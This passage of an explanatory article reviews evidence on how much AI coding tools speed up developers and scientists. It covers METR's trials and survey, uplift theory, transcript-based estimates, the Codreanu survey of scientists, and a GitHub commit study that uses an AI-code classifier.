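If the developer withholds the three tasks that suit AI, the trial will find a change of about −5%, when the true figure is −26%. The coin flip doesn't correct this, because it only makes the two groups comparable among the tasks that people submit. A larger sample of developers like this one would only make the estimate of −5% more precise.

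The real bias may be smaller than in this example, since METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. TFD checked the data for signs of bias and found a change of −12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, against −5% on the rest. He then estimated a change of roughly −20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the biggest gains in the sample. He deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, but the true effect on the missing tasks can't be calculated because nobody submitted them.

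METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. A developer who would have worked 20 hours gave up $1,000 by refusing, even though they could choose the work. In effect, these developers wanted more than that to do without AI for about half of the time. Their refusal is a rough sign of how much they thought AI was worth to them, which the trial didn't capture because it left them out. But their beliefs may have been wrong, since developers in the first trial had badly misjudged how AI affected the time their work took.

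Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. If developers give up on hard tasks, the ones they finish will be mostly easy, and working without AI will look faster than it is. The equation from the first trial can adjust for tasks that developers expected to be long, but not for difficulties that nobody foresaw.

Agents also made it unclear what to time. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, the agent left clock time unchanged but cut the developer's time on the task by 67%. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

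METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the acceleration material. The conclusion relies partly on conversations with participants, which is a weakness because participants in the first trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The stronger argument is that refusals, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks all make AI look less helpful than it was. The first trial may have had some of the same bias, because developers also chose their tasks knowing they might have to do them without AI. But they expected less from AI then, so they had less reason to withhold tasks.

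### What the minutes leave out

Comparing completion times only makes sense if the work is equally good with and without AI. In the first trial, strict reviewers helped to ensure this, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in quality. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they hadn't, but the gap could be due to chance. In the second trial, some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

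Suppose a developer fixes a bug in 100 minutes by hand. With AI the fix also takes 100 minutes, but it comes with tests and documentation that would have taken another 50 minutes to write. The measured change in time is 0%, but compared with doing all of that work by hand, it is −33%. Which figure is better depends on whether anyone needed the tests and documentation, and that can't be determined from the developer's hours. A trial can also overstate the benefit. If AI gets the fix done in 70 minutes but leaves code that another volunteer has to clean up a year later, the trial records a 30% saving and misses the second volunteer's time.

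METR also left out the reviewer's time, because it counted only the minutes of the person who did the task. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found evidence that this can matter when they followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revising. The firms had paid staff and chose when to adopt the tools, so the finding may not carry over to volunteers.

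*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI. The researchers found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. But people may learn less from work they hand over to AI. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a study in which students with coding agents initially completed more of their tasks but understood the code less well. Weaker understanding would harm a project like jsdom, which depends on one person knowing how a million lines of code fit together.

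Researchers can measure code quality as well as time. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) timed developers who program industrial robots and had the team lead rate their code. For a debugging task, the lead counted how many of eight planted errors each person had fixed. The lead knew who had used AI, which could have biased the ratings, though it was less likely to bias the error count. An open-source trial could easily hide this from reviewers, at least when the code itself didn't reveal it, and that would be an improvement.

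A task can score well on time and quality and still not be worth doing. METR's first trial comes close to measuring uplift on old tasks, meaning how many times faster people do their pre-AI tasks when they use AI. The uplift was about 0.84, so developers were slower with AI. In the second trial, some developers said they now took on different tasks that suited agents, so the time saved on those tasks may not match the value gained.

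### Trials since then

METR listed several ways to repair the design. It could run shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that people would stick to the rules. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each developer would do everything either with AI or without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR (2026) has since tried a survey with separate questions about speed and value. It has also tried estimating time saved from transcripts of agents at work.

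In November 2026, METR piloted another option, which was to give everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both far newer than the models in the first trial. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the result shows how much better one model was than the other, but not how long the work would take without AI.

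*Let the Agent Do It?* reports a field study at Microsoft that linked Claude Code and a command-line version of Copilot to lasting increases in the number of pull requests developers merged, though pull requests have the same weakness as a measure here as in Cui's experiments. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, with a typical study using five. They conclude that the tools can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings. The models also keep changing, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

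The fixed task prevents participants from withholding work, and it makes quality easy to compare because everyone is trying to lower the same number. But it loses the new feature of METR's first trial, that people worked on their own projects. Most open-source work has no single number to improve, and much of its value depends on someone who knows the project choosing the right thing to fix.

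## Surveys of developers and scientists: time saved and value added

METR's second trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Surveys avoid this because people only have to imagine working without it. Researchers can also ask them about the value of their work as well as the time it took. But people are not very good at imagining how they would work without AI. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged its effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

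In two 2026 surveys, people reported large time savings but less certain gains in what they got done. Programmers, researchers and other technical workers typically said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, but many had a growing backlog of untested ideas.

### One question about speed and three about value

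Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. It asked how much AI sped up their tasks, and the median answer was 3x. It then asked about value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". It put this question in three ways, roughly as follows:

- Without AI, how many months would you have needed to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
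- If your team had to replace you with people just like you who had no AI, how many would it need?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median gain in value ranged from 40% to 100% (1.4x to 2x), depending on the wording of the question.

The three answers were only moderately correlated, although they should be consistent with each other. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half as much value in one month. Replacing that person should take at least two people, and probably more, because people who share a job lose time coordinating. But the fractions of value didn't match the numbers of months, and respondents didn't clearly give higher numbers for replacements than for months. METR also let respondents say which question they found most intuitive, and using only those answers gave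 broadly similar results.

On one of METR's value questions, the median respondent remembered a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027. The 2025 figure is doubtful because METR's first trial, which was running at about that time, found that AI slowed developers down. That trial measured time rather than value and involved different people, but they had also expected AI to make them about 1.3 times as fast. If people exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the growth from 1.3x to 2x could still be right even though both numbers are too high, but nobody has checked whether they do. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their forecasts match the gains they later report.

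### Who answered

The largest group of respondents was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months and using coding agents for 7 months. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. METR found respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each.

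Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, which could bias the results if the people who replied gained more or less from AI than those who didn't. For example, if half of a group of 1,000 programmers have gained 3x from AI and the other half 1.2x, the true average is 2.1x. If 3% of the first half reply to a survey but only 1% of the second, there will be 15 replies of 3x and 5 of 1.2x, which average 2.55x. The survey could also underestimate the average if the people who gain most from AI are too busy to reply, but METR suspects that its respondents had thought about AI more than most people or had unusual views on it.

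METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses for poor quality. It gave points for suspicious answers, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind, and dropped anyone with more than five points. The filter was lenient. For example, METR gave no points for inconsistent answers to two value questions unless they differed by a factor of three or more. About two-thirds of respondents had at least one suspicious answer, most often because the hours they gave for different kinds of work added up to an impossible total.

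METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR thinks the most likely reason is that they knew about the first trial and corrected their answers, though they may have corrected too far, or their work may suit AI less well. If knowing about the trial did change their answers, then what people have read about AI's benefits affects their estimates of their own benefits, which is a problem for any survey of this kind.

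METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two had made work public, and METR is confident that both overstated its value. METR was suspicious of two others because they described AI agents doing things it doubted agents could do. One person seemed to have agents completing an impressive amount of work, although METR thought this was better described as an increase in output than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. Seven extreme answers out of 349 hardly affect a median.

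As another check, METR asked what people would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR considers the answers to this willingness-to-accept question weak evidence. Some people named sums above their whole estimated salary, which an AI model had guessed from their employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their work, so they have little reason to pay for all of it. METR suggests asking managers instead, or actually taking away some people's AI for a month.

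### Why three times the speed is not three times the value

People change what they work on when some of it becomes quicker. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) treat the hours that a task takes as its price, and apply the theory that economists use to measure changes in the cost of living. They call the tasks that a person did before AI the old tasks, and the tasks that the same person chooses once AI is available the new tasks. This gives three measures of AI's effect, or uplift:

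> Uplift on old tasks = hours the old tasks take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI
>
> Uplift on new tasks = hours the new tasks would take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI
>
> Uplift in value = value of the work done with AI ÷ value of the work done without AI

Under certain assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the other two:

> uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

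METR illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests. Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
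|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or 33%, and the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or 50%. The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of extra documents. METR uses this formula:

> Value = √(documents × pull requests)

Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 without AI to √(4 × 8) = 5.66 with it, a gain of 41%. Without AI, the engineer would have to work about 11.3 hours a day to produce as much.

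The 41% gain must fall between 33% and 50%. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything, which would have raised the value by 33%. The engineer chose a different mix, so that mix must be at least as good. Before AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, or about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests, worth 3.77. The engineer preferred four of each, so the old work must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new work, and the gain can't exceed 50%.

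The range widens when AI has a bigger effect on one task than on another. In METR's second example, an engineer takes five hours to complete a pull request without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. The uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. If asked "how much faster are you?", the engineer could honestly answer either 67% or 200%.

### Tasks that people do because they are cheap

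Cunningham and Whitfill are most concerned about tasks that nobody would have bothered with before AI, which they call "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost as much as a Toyota, when people had been expecting all cars to get cheaper. Someone who now buys a Cadillac hasn't gained the full difference in price, because they would never have paid the old price.

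One of the two researchers started making personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier AI tools had made apps quicker to build, but not quick enough for him to bother. Suppose an app would take him 40 hours by hand, 10 hours with the earlier tools and one hour now, and he makes five. Measured by hours alone, AI saved him 39 hours an app, or 195 in total. But he chose not to make the apps when they would have taken 10 hours each, so each was worth less than 10 hours of his time. His gain is therefore less than 9 hours an app, or 45 in total, and possibly much less.

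Cunningham and Whitfill also explain this with a demand curve, which shows how many apps he would make at each number of hours per app. The true gain is the area under the curve between the old hours per app and the new. Uplift on new tasks overstates the gain because it replaces that area with a rectangle, as if he had wanted all five apps even at 40 hours each. Uplift on old tasks understates it because it counts only the apps he was making when each took the old number of hours, and he was making none.

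A few such tasks are enough to produce the speed gains in METR's survey. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, the academic spends 4 hours on the website and 36 on everything else. Without AI, the same work would have taken 120 + 36 = 156 hours, so the academic could accurately report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is about as useful as four more hours of the usual research, the week's work is worth about the same as before. METR had expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value in its survey wasn't larger.

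Such tasks can still be worth something to users, like the old bug that jsdom's maintainer finally fixed.

### When the inequality fails

The inequality relies on the person dividing their time to produce the most value, which requires knowing how much AI speeds up each task. The developers in METR's first trial didn't know this. People may also choose tasks because they enjoy them or want to learn a new tool, and METR acknowledges that the inequality can then reverse.

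Suppose the engineer in the first example enjoys writing documents with AI, although it saves no time. The engineer spends six hours a day on documents and two on pull requests, and so produces six documents and four pull requests. That work would take 10 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 10 ÷ 8, or 25%. The value is √(6 × 4) = 4.9, a gain of 22%. Both are now below the uplift on old tasks, which is still 33%.

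Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value. This is doubtful for a free library whose maintainer fixes the most serious bugs first. If returns diminish, so that four times as much work is worth only twice as much, the engineer's move from four pull requests to eight raises value by 19%, less than the 33% uplift on old tasks. The inequality would still hold if the uplift in value meant the extra hours needed to match the new work without AI. But users care about how useful the fixes are, and that would rise by only 19%.

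There is also no natural way to divide work into tasks. "Writing" might count as one task that AI speeds up a little, or as twenty, some of which it speeds up a lot. METR raises this problem with Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that the Claude chatbot increases productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast. They then used a standard approximation, 0.11 × ln(5), which gives roughly 17%. The 11% comes from official lists of what each occupation does, such as preparing reports and memos, but the 80% comes from the particular memos people chose to give Claude. If Claude is much less help with the other memos, the estimate is too high.

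The approximation also assumes that people don't change how they split their time. Cunningham calculates how much this matters when a tool makes someone five times as fast at tasks that used to take up 10% of their time. Output rises by 17.5% if the split stays the same, by only 8.7% if every task is needed in fixed proportions, and by 400% if the person can drop everything else and do only the faster tasks. So even with perfect data on speed and on the old use of time, the gain could be anywhere from about 9% to 400%.

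### Estimating time saved from records of work

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by examining records of their work with AI and estimating how long it would have taken by hand. Amy Deng of METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. One AI model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. The second model was told to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

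To estimate the time with AI, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed something. Dividing the estimated time without AI by this figure gave time savings of about 1.5x to 13x.

| Staff member | Average main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 11.6x |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.3x |
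| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1x |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9x |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3x |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2x |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1x |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that person A produced about 130 hours of ordinary engineering work a day. A often had more than ten sessions open and left agents running for hours, which the first METR trial didn't allow for because developers worked on one task at a time. But A also used AI for things that an engineer without it would probably have skipped. In the session with the largest saving, A typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken a human 785 minutes, a saving of 196x.

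METR describes these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made its staff. Transcripts record new tasks, so at best they measure the highest of the three uplifts. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them, with 47% of the estimated hours, wouldn't have existed without AI. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours, then spends four hours in meetings at normal speed, does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which is 2.5x. By the same arithmetic, person G's 2.1x falls to less than 1.2x over an eight-hour day.

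The judge's estimates are also rough. METR compared them with 34 estimates by staff and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too long. When several staff members estimated their own time savings at the end of the day, all of them gave lower numbers than Deng's method did. The method may also miss some of the time spent with AI, because it doesn't count time a person spends reading an agent's code without typing, even if that lasts half an hour.

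Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a version of the method to Codex, OpenAI's open-source programming agent, whose public code history shows who changed what and when. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each of the project's 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier.

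No one can do more than 24 hours of work in a day unaided, so this looks like strong evidence that AI saved time. But it depends on the judges' estimates, and for the typical pull request the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. The 2% is also just two days out of 101, since the project had only recently started. The share was about 1% in the next two quarters and then jumped to 5% in early 2026, so the rise is real even if its starting point is uncertain. Epoch AI also assigned hours to the days on which people saved their changes, so if someone worked on a feature all week and saved it on Friday, the whole week's work would count as Friday's.

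Like METR, Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. It also warns that a longer or more complex change isn't necessarily more valuable.

### Seven hours a week for scientists

Scientists' papers and data are often free too. In September 2026, economists at Google, Google DeepMind and several universities published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of how scientists use AI. It combines about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The economists matched all three to one list of scientific tasks to compare what people use general chatbots and specialised models for. The figures for time saved come from the survey.

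The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that this may have brought in too many frequent users of AI. Nearly half of the respondents used AI every day.

The headline saving of nearly seven hours a week is the average among scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, gives the average as 6.9 hours and these scientists' share of the sample as about three-quarters. If the remaining quarter saved nothing, the average for everyone was about five hours, and it was lower if some of them lost time by using AI.

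These savings are much smaller than those in METR's survey. A scientist who saves 6.9 hours in a 40-hour week does what would have been 46.9 hours of work, an uplift of 1.17x. Being three times as fast all week would mean saving 80 hours. METR's respondents were probably heavier users of coding agents, but the wording of the question may also matter. People can easily say they were "three times as fast" when only one or two tasks went very quickly, whereas people asked for a number of hours may check their answer against the length of their week.

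Scientists also have to check AI's output. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. If respondents didn't subtract checking time from their answers, the real savings are smaller than reported.

In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. On average, the academics followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. The messages can't show how long the academics spent checking the output outside ChatGPT.

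The scientists in Codreanu's survey mostly put the time they saved back into research. DeepTech reports they spent nearly 30% of it on producing more, about 20% on running experiments and collecting data, and about another 20% on harder problems. More than 80% thought their own or their lab's output had risen over the past three years.

### More ideas than anyone can test

About 41% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. When asked what limited them most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer.

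A lab might come up with 10 ideas a week but be able to test only 8. If AI raises the number of ideas to 15 but doesn't speed up the tests, the lab can still test only 8.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas a week | 10 | 15 |
| Ideas tested a week | 8 | 8 |
| Ideas added to the backlog each week | 2 | 7 |
| Backlog after 50 weeks | 100 | 350 |

A lab can become 50% more productive at having ideas yet complete no more research than before. A survey of time saved would record a benefit, because the scientists spend less time on each idea. Liao and colleagues argue similarly that, in science as a whole, faster work on some tasks may do little for progress if other essential tasks are still slow.

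The lab's backlog was growing even without AI, so a scientist's report of a growing backlog doesn't prove that AI caused it. A longer list of ideas can still be useful. Suppose the lab can test eight ideas a week, AI raises the number of new ideas from ten to fifteen, and one in five is good. The lab then has three good ideas a week instead of two. If its scientists can recognise the good ones, they will test all three, and discoveries will rise by half with no extra tests. If they have to pick at random, they will test an average of 1.6 good ideas a week with or without AI. If the five ideas AI adds are all bad, picking at random will reduce that average to about 1.1.

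The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers hadn't looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. He hopes AI will also help scientists choose among hypotheses by scoring their feasibility, novelty and likely value.

The time AI saves could relieve the bottleneck if scientists spent it in the lab. DeepTech reports that scientists in many fields spend nearly eight hours a week on experiments and data collection. Spending a fifth of seven saved hours this way would add 1.4 hours, or about 17%, and let the example lab test 9.4 ideas a week instead of 8. This only works where the scientists' own time limits testing. If the lab is waiting for cells to grow or for its turn on a microscope, the extra hours will make no difference.

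Results are much easier to test in some fields than in others. Researchers can often test a new algorithm on a computer, and software can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. For a predicted protein, researchers have to make it and test it in a living system. Automated labs can do some of this work, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments. Animal studies are much harder to automate, he said, and the labs can be prohibitively expensive. DeepTech describes one attempt to expand capacity, a $20 million automated lab at Northwestern University meant to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years.

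Scientists can also finish more research by choosing questions that are easier to test. Nearly half of those surveyed said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and DeepTech reports that fewer than 30% had become more willing to take on risky ones. Yet more than 60% said that AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. Gamble reports Codreanu's explanation that AI can widen what scientists think is possible by suggesting ideas from other fields, but that they still tend to choose safer projects. If a lab went from testing eight hard ideas a week to testing ten easy ones, it would complete 25% more research, but its discoveries could be worth less.

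## Estimating AI's effect from 30 million GitHub commits

Surveys rely on people guessing how they would have worked without AI. GitHub has a dated record of what programmers did, so researchers who can tell which code AI wrote can estimate its effect from that record instead. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024, and that using it this much raised a developer's quarterly commits by 3.6%. They value the extra code at $23 billion to $38 billion a year.

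The 29% estimate was reasonable for its time but is now badly out of date. The dollar figure is less reliable, and it measures the labour of paid programmers, not what free code is worth to its users.

### How to recognise code that AI wrote

A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job, such as converting a date from one format to another. To train a program to tell AI-written functions from human ones, the researchers needed examples of known origin. Most of their human examples were Python functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. Because coding styles change, they also added later human examples from HumanEval, a family of test sets for programming ability.

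Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues made the AI examples in two steps. One language model described each human function in English, including its inputs and outputs, and a second model wrote a function from that description alone. The two functions in each pair did roughly the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject. Using two models also kept the AI version from following the original too closely. In an earlier version of the study, from June 2025, they report using 4,000 human functions and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4o mini (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025).

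The classifier uses GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, to turn each function into a list of numbers that reflects its words, its comments and how data moves between its variables. A final layer turns these numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. On examples kept out of training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.96, which means that when given one AI function and one human function, it scores the AI function higher 96% of the time. Daniotti and colleagues also report an average true-positive rate of 0.95.

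Even a classifier this good will give the wrong overall share unless someone corrects for its mistakes. The 2025 version uses this formula:

> AI share = (share marked as AI − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of AI functions that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of human functions that it wrongly marks as AI. Suppose AI wrote 290 out of 1,000 functions, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also marks 10% of the other 710. It marks 261 + 71 = 332 functions in total. The formula gives (33.2% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 29%, which is the true share.

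The correction fails if the error rates differ in real code. Programmers who read a lot of AI code may start to write like it. If that raised the false-positive rate to 15%, the same 332 marks would mean a true share of only 24%. Nobody can check this directly for 2024, because nobody knows who wrote each function. The estimated share for 2020 was about zero, as it should have been, which is somewhat reassuring.

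New models are another problem. Shihab (2024) warns that people usually tune these detectors to particular models without checking them systematically on others. Daniotti and colleagues checked theirs on newer models and on code from real conversations with chatbots. It still worked, though less accurately, and retraining it on the newer models' code helped. The models they tried included Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, which are all now old (*Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, 2026).

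### The 29% share

The sample covers 2019 to 2024. It includes 100,097 US developers who contributed to open-source Python projects, plus 2,000 randomly chosen developers a year from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The researchers ran the classifier on 5 million functions from these developers' commits. In the 2025 version, they kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, so the share largely leaves out small edits.

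In the United States, use of AI jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the end of 2024, AI wrote 29% of functions there, 23% to 24% in France and Germany, and 20% in India. The shares in China and Russia were lower, though many Chinese programmers use a different site, Gitee, which the study doesn't cover. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced for 27%.

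Daniotti and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Amazon had claimed similar shares for their own code. This suggests the 29% wasn't specific to open-source Python, though company claims are weak evidence.

### Comparing each developer with their own past

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would be misleading, because keen programmers may both try more tools and write more code. The researchers instead compared each US developer's output in one quarter with the same person's output in other quarters. The equation in the 2025 version is:

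> log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

The developer effect accounts for anything about a person that stays the same, such as talent or a habit of saving work often, and the quarter effect for changes that affect everyone at once. The researchers calculated the AI share by averaging the classifier's results over eight of the developer's functions from around the same time.

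Suppose a developer makes 100 commits in a quarter without AI and 110 in a later quarter when AI writes 29% of her functions. If commits by developers whose use of AI hadn't changed rose by 6% over the same period, the equation implies that she would have made 106 without AI. The other four are the estimated effect of AI, a gain of about 3.8%.

The published estimate is that developers make 3.6% more commits when they go from using no AI to having it write 29% of their functions. This implies a β of about 0.12, so a developer who let AI write every function would make about 13% more commits than with no AI.

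The comparison can't control for changes that affect one developer at one time. A developer who starts a new project may commit more often because there is a lot to build, and may use more AI because AI does well in small, new codebases. The equation would count all the extra commits as an effect of AI. Losing a job could bias the estimate in the same way, by giving a developer more time for open source. The bias can also go the other way, if people turn to AI when they are stuck and getting little done.

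The researchers ran a placebo test on the years before 2022, when nearly everything the classifier marked as AI was a false alarm. If programmers whose style looked like AI's simply committed more, these false alarms should have predicted more commits, but they didn't. However, the test's 95% confidence interval for β runs from about −0.28 to +0.06, so it can't rule out a bias nearly as large as that version's main estimate of 0.07. It also can't detect the new-project problem, because before 2022 nobody had a reason to use more AI when starting a new project.

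Errors in measuring AI use probably make the estimate too low. Eight functions are a small sample of someone's work, and random errors in the AI share weaken its measured relation to commits. The estimated effect grew when the researchers averaged over more functions. They write in the 2025 version that the design "is not optimized for identifying causal effects", but the published abstract makes the causal claim that output "consequently increased".

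The study also doesn't record how many hours people worked. If AI makes a hobby more fun, as it did for jsdom's maintainer, people may spend more time on it, and their commits would rise even if they did no more per hour.

### Experienced developers and beginners

The whole gain came from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2% at the 29% level of use. Early-career developers used AI more, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect for them. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes.

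Beginners may still have benefited by learning faster or attempting things they couldn't have done before, neither of which has to produce more commits. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied developers on the open-source projects of US public companies and also found that AI made senior developers more productive at coding. Junior developers, however, created more valuable projects. Ye's explanation is that routine coding no longer proves much about a programmer's ability, so people building a career turn to more creative work.

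AI users also tried about 2.7% more new combinations of libraries at the 29% level. The researchers take this as a sign that people were moving into unfamiliar kinds of programming. The result barely changed when they counted only the 5,000 most common combinations, so obscure libraries suggested by AI tools don't explain it. Again, only experienced developers showed the gain.

### From commits to dollars

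To turn 3.6% more commits into money, Daniotti and colleagues estimate how much the United States spends on programming labour and take 3.6% of it. To include people who program for only part of their working time, the 2025 version takes these steps:

1. Take about 17,000 tasks that O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists for almost 900 occupations. Use survey data on how often workers do each task to estimate its share of their time.
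2. Ask a language model, Llama 3.3, how much of each task is programming.
3. Multiply the programming share of each occupation's time by its pay and number of workers, and add up the results.
4. Multiply the total by the percentage rise in commits.

Suppose an occupation has 30,000 workers who earn $100,000 a year and spend 40% of their time on data analysis, half of which is programming. Programming takes 20% of their time and costs $600 million a year. A gain of 3.6% is then worth $21.6 million.

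The second step involves a lot of guesswork. The researchers worded the question to Llama in three ways, and changing only the wording moved the national total from $440 billion to $641 billion.

Between the two versions of the study, the final estimate more than doubled.

| | June 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 80 million | More than 30 million |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
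| AI share, US, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| Rise in commits at that share | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Annual US spending on programming labour | $400–600 billion | $637–1,063 billion |
| Annual value of AI | $9.6–14.4 billion | $23–38 billion |

At the low end, the value is 2.4 times as large as in the 2025 version, because the commit effect is 1.5 times as large and the spending about 1.6 times. The spending rose partly because the published version counts total labour costs, based on official data, rather than wages. The researchers also moved from 2023 to 2024 wage data. The commit effect grew after they changed the sample. Revising the paper didn't change AI's actual value in 2024, so the difference between the versions roughly shows how much the estimate depends on choices like these.

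Both ends of the published range use 3.6%, so the range reflects uncertainty about spending but not about AI's effect. Daniotti and colleagues also vary the effect. If AI helps only with Python, which is about 17% of code on GitHub, the value falls to between $4 billion and $6 billion. If they use the larger effects from experiments such as Peng's and Cui's, it rises to between $38 billion and $167 billion. They conclude that AI was worth at least tens of billions of dollars a year to the US economy, although their Python-only estimate is below that.

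### Whose benefit the dollars measure

The study uses free, open-source code only to estimate how much AI helps with programming. Its dollar figure is based on the pay of people who program at work, including on private software.

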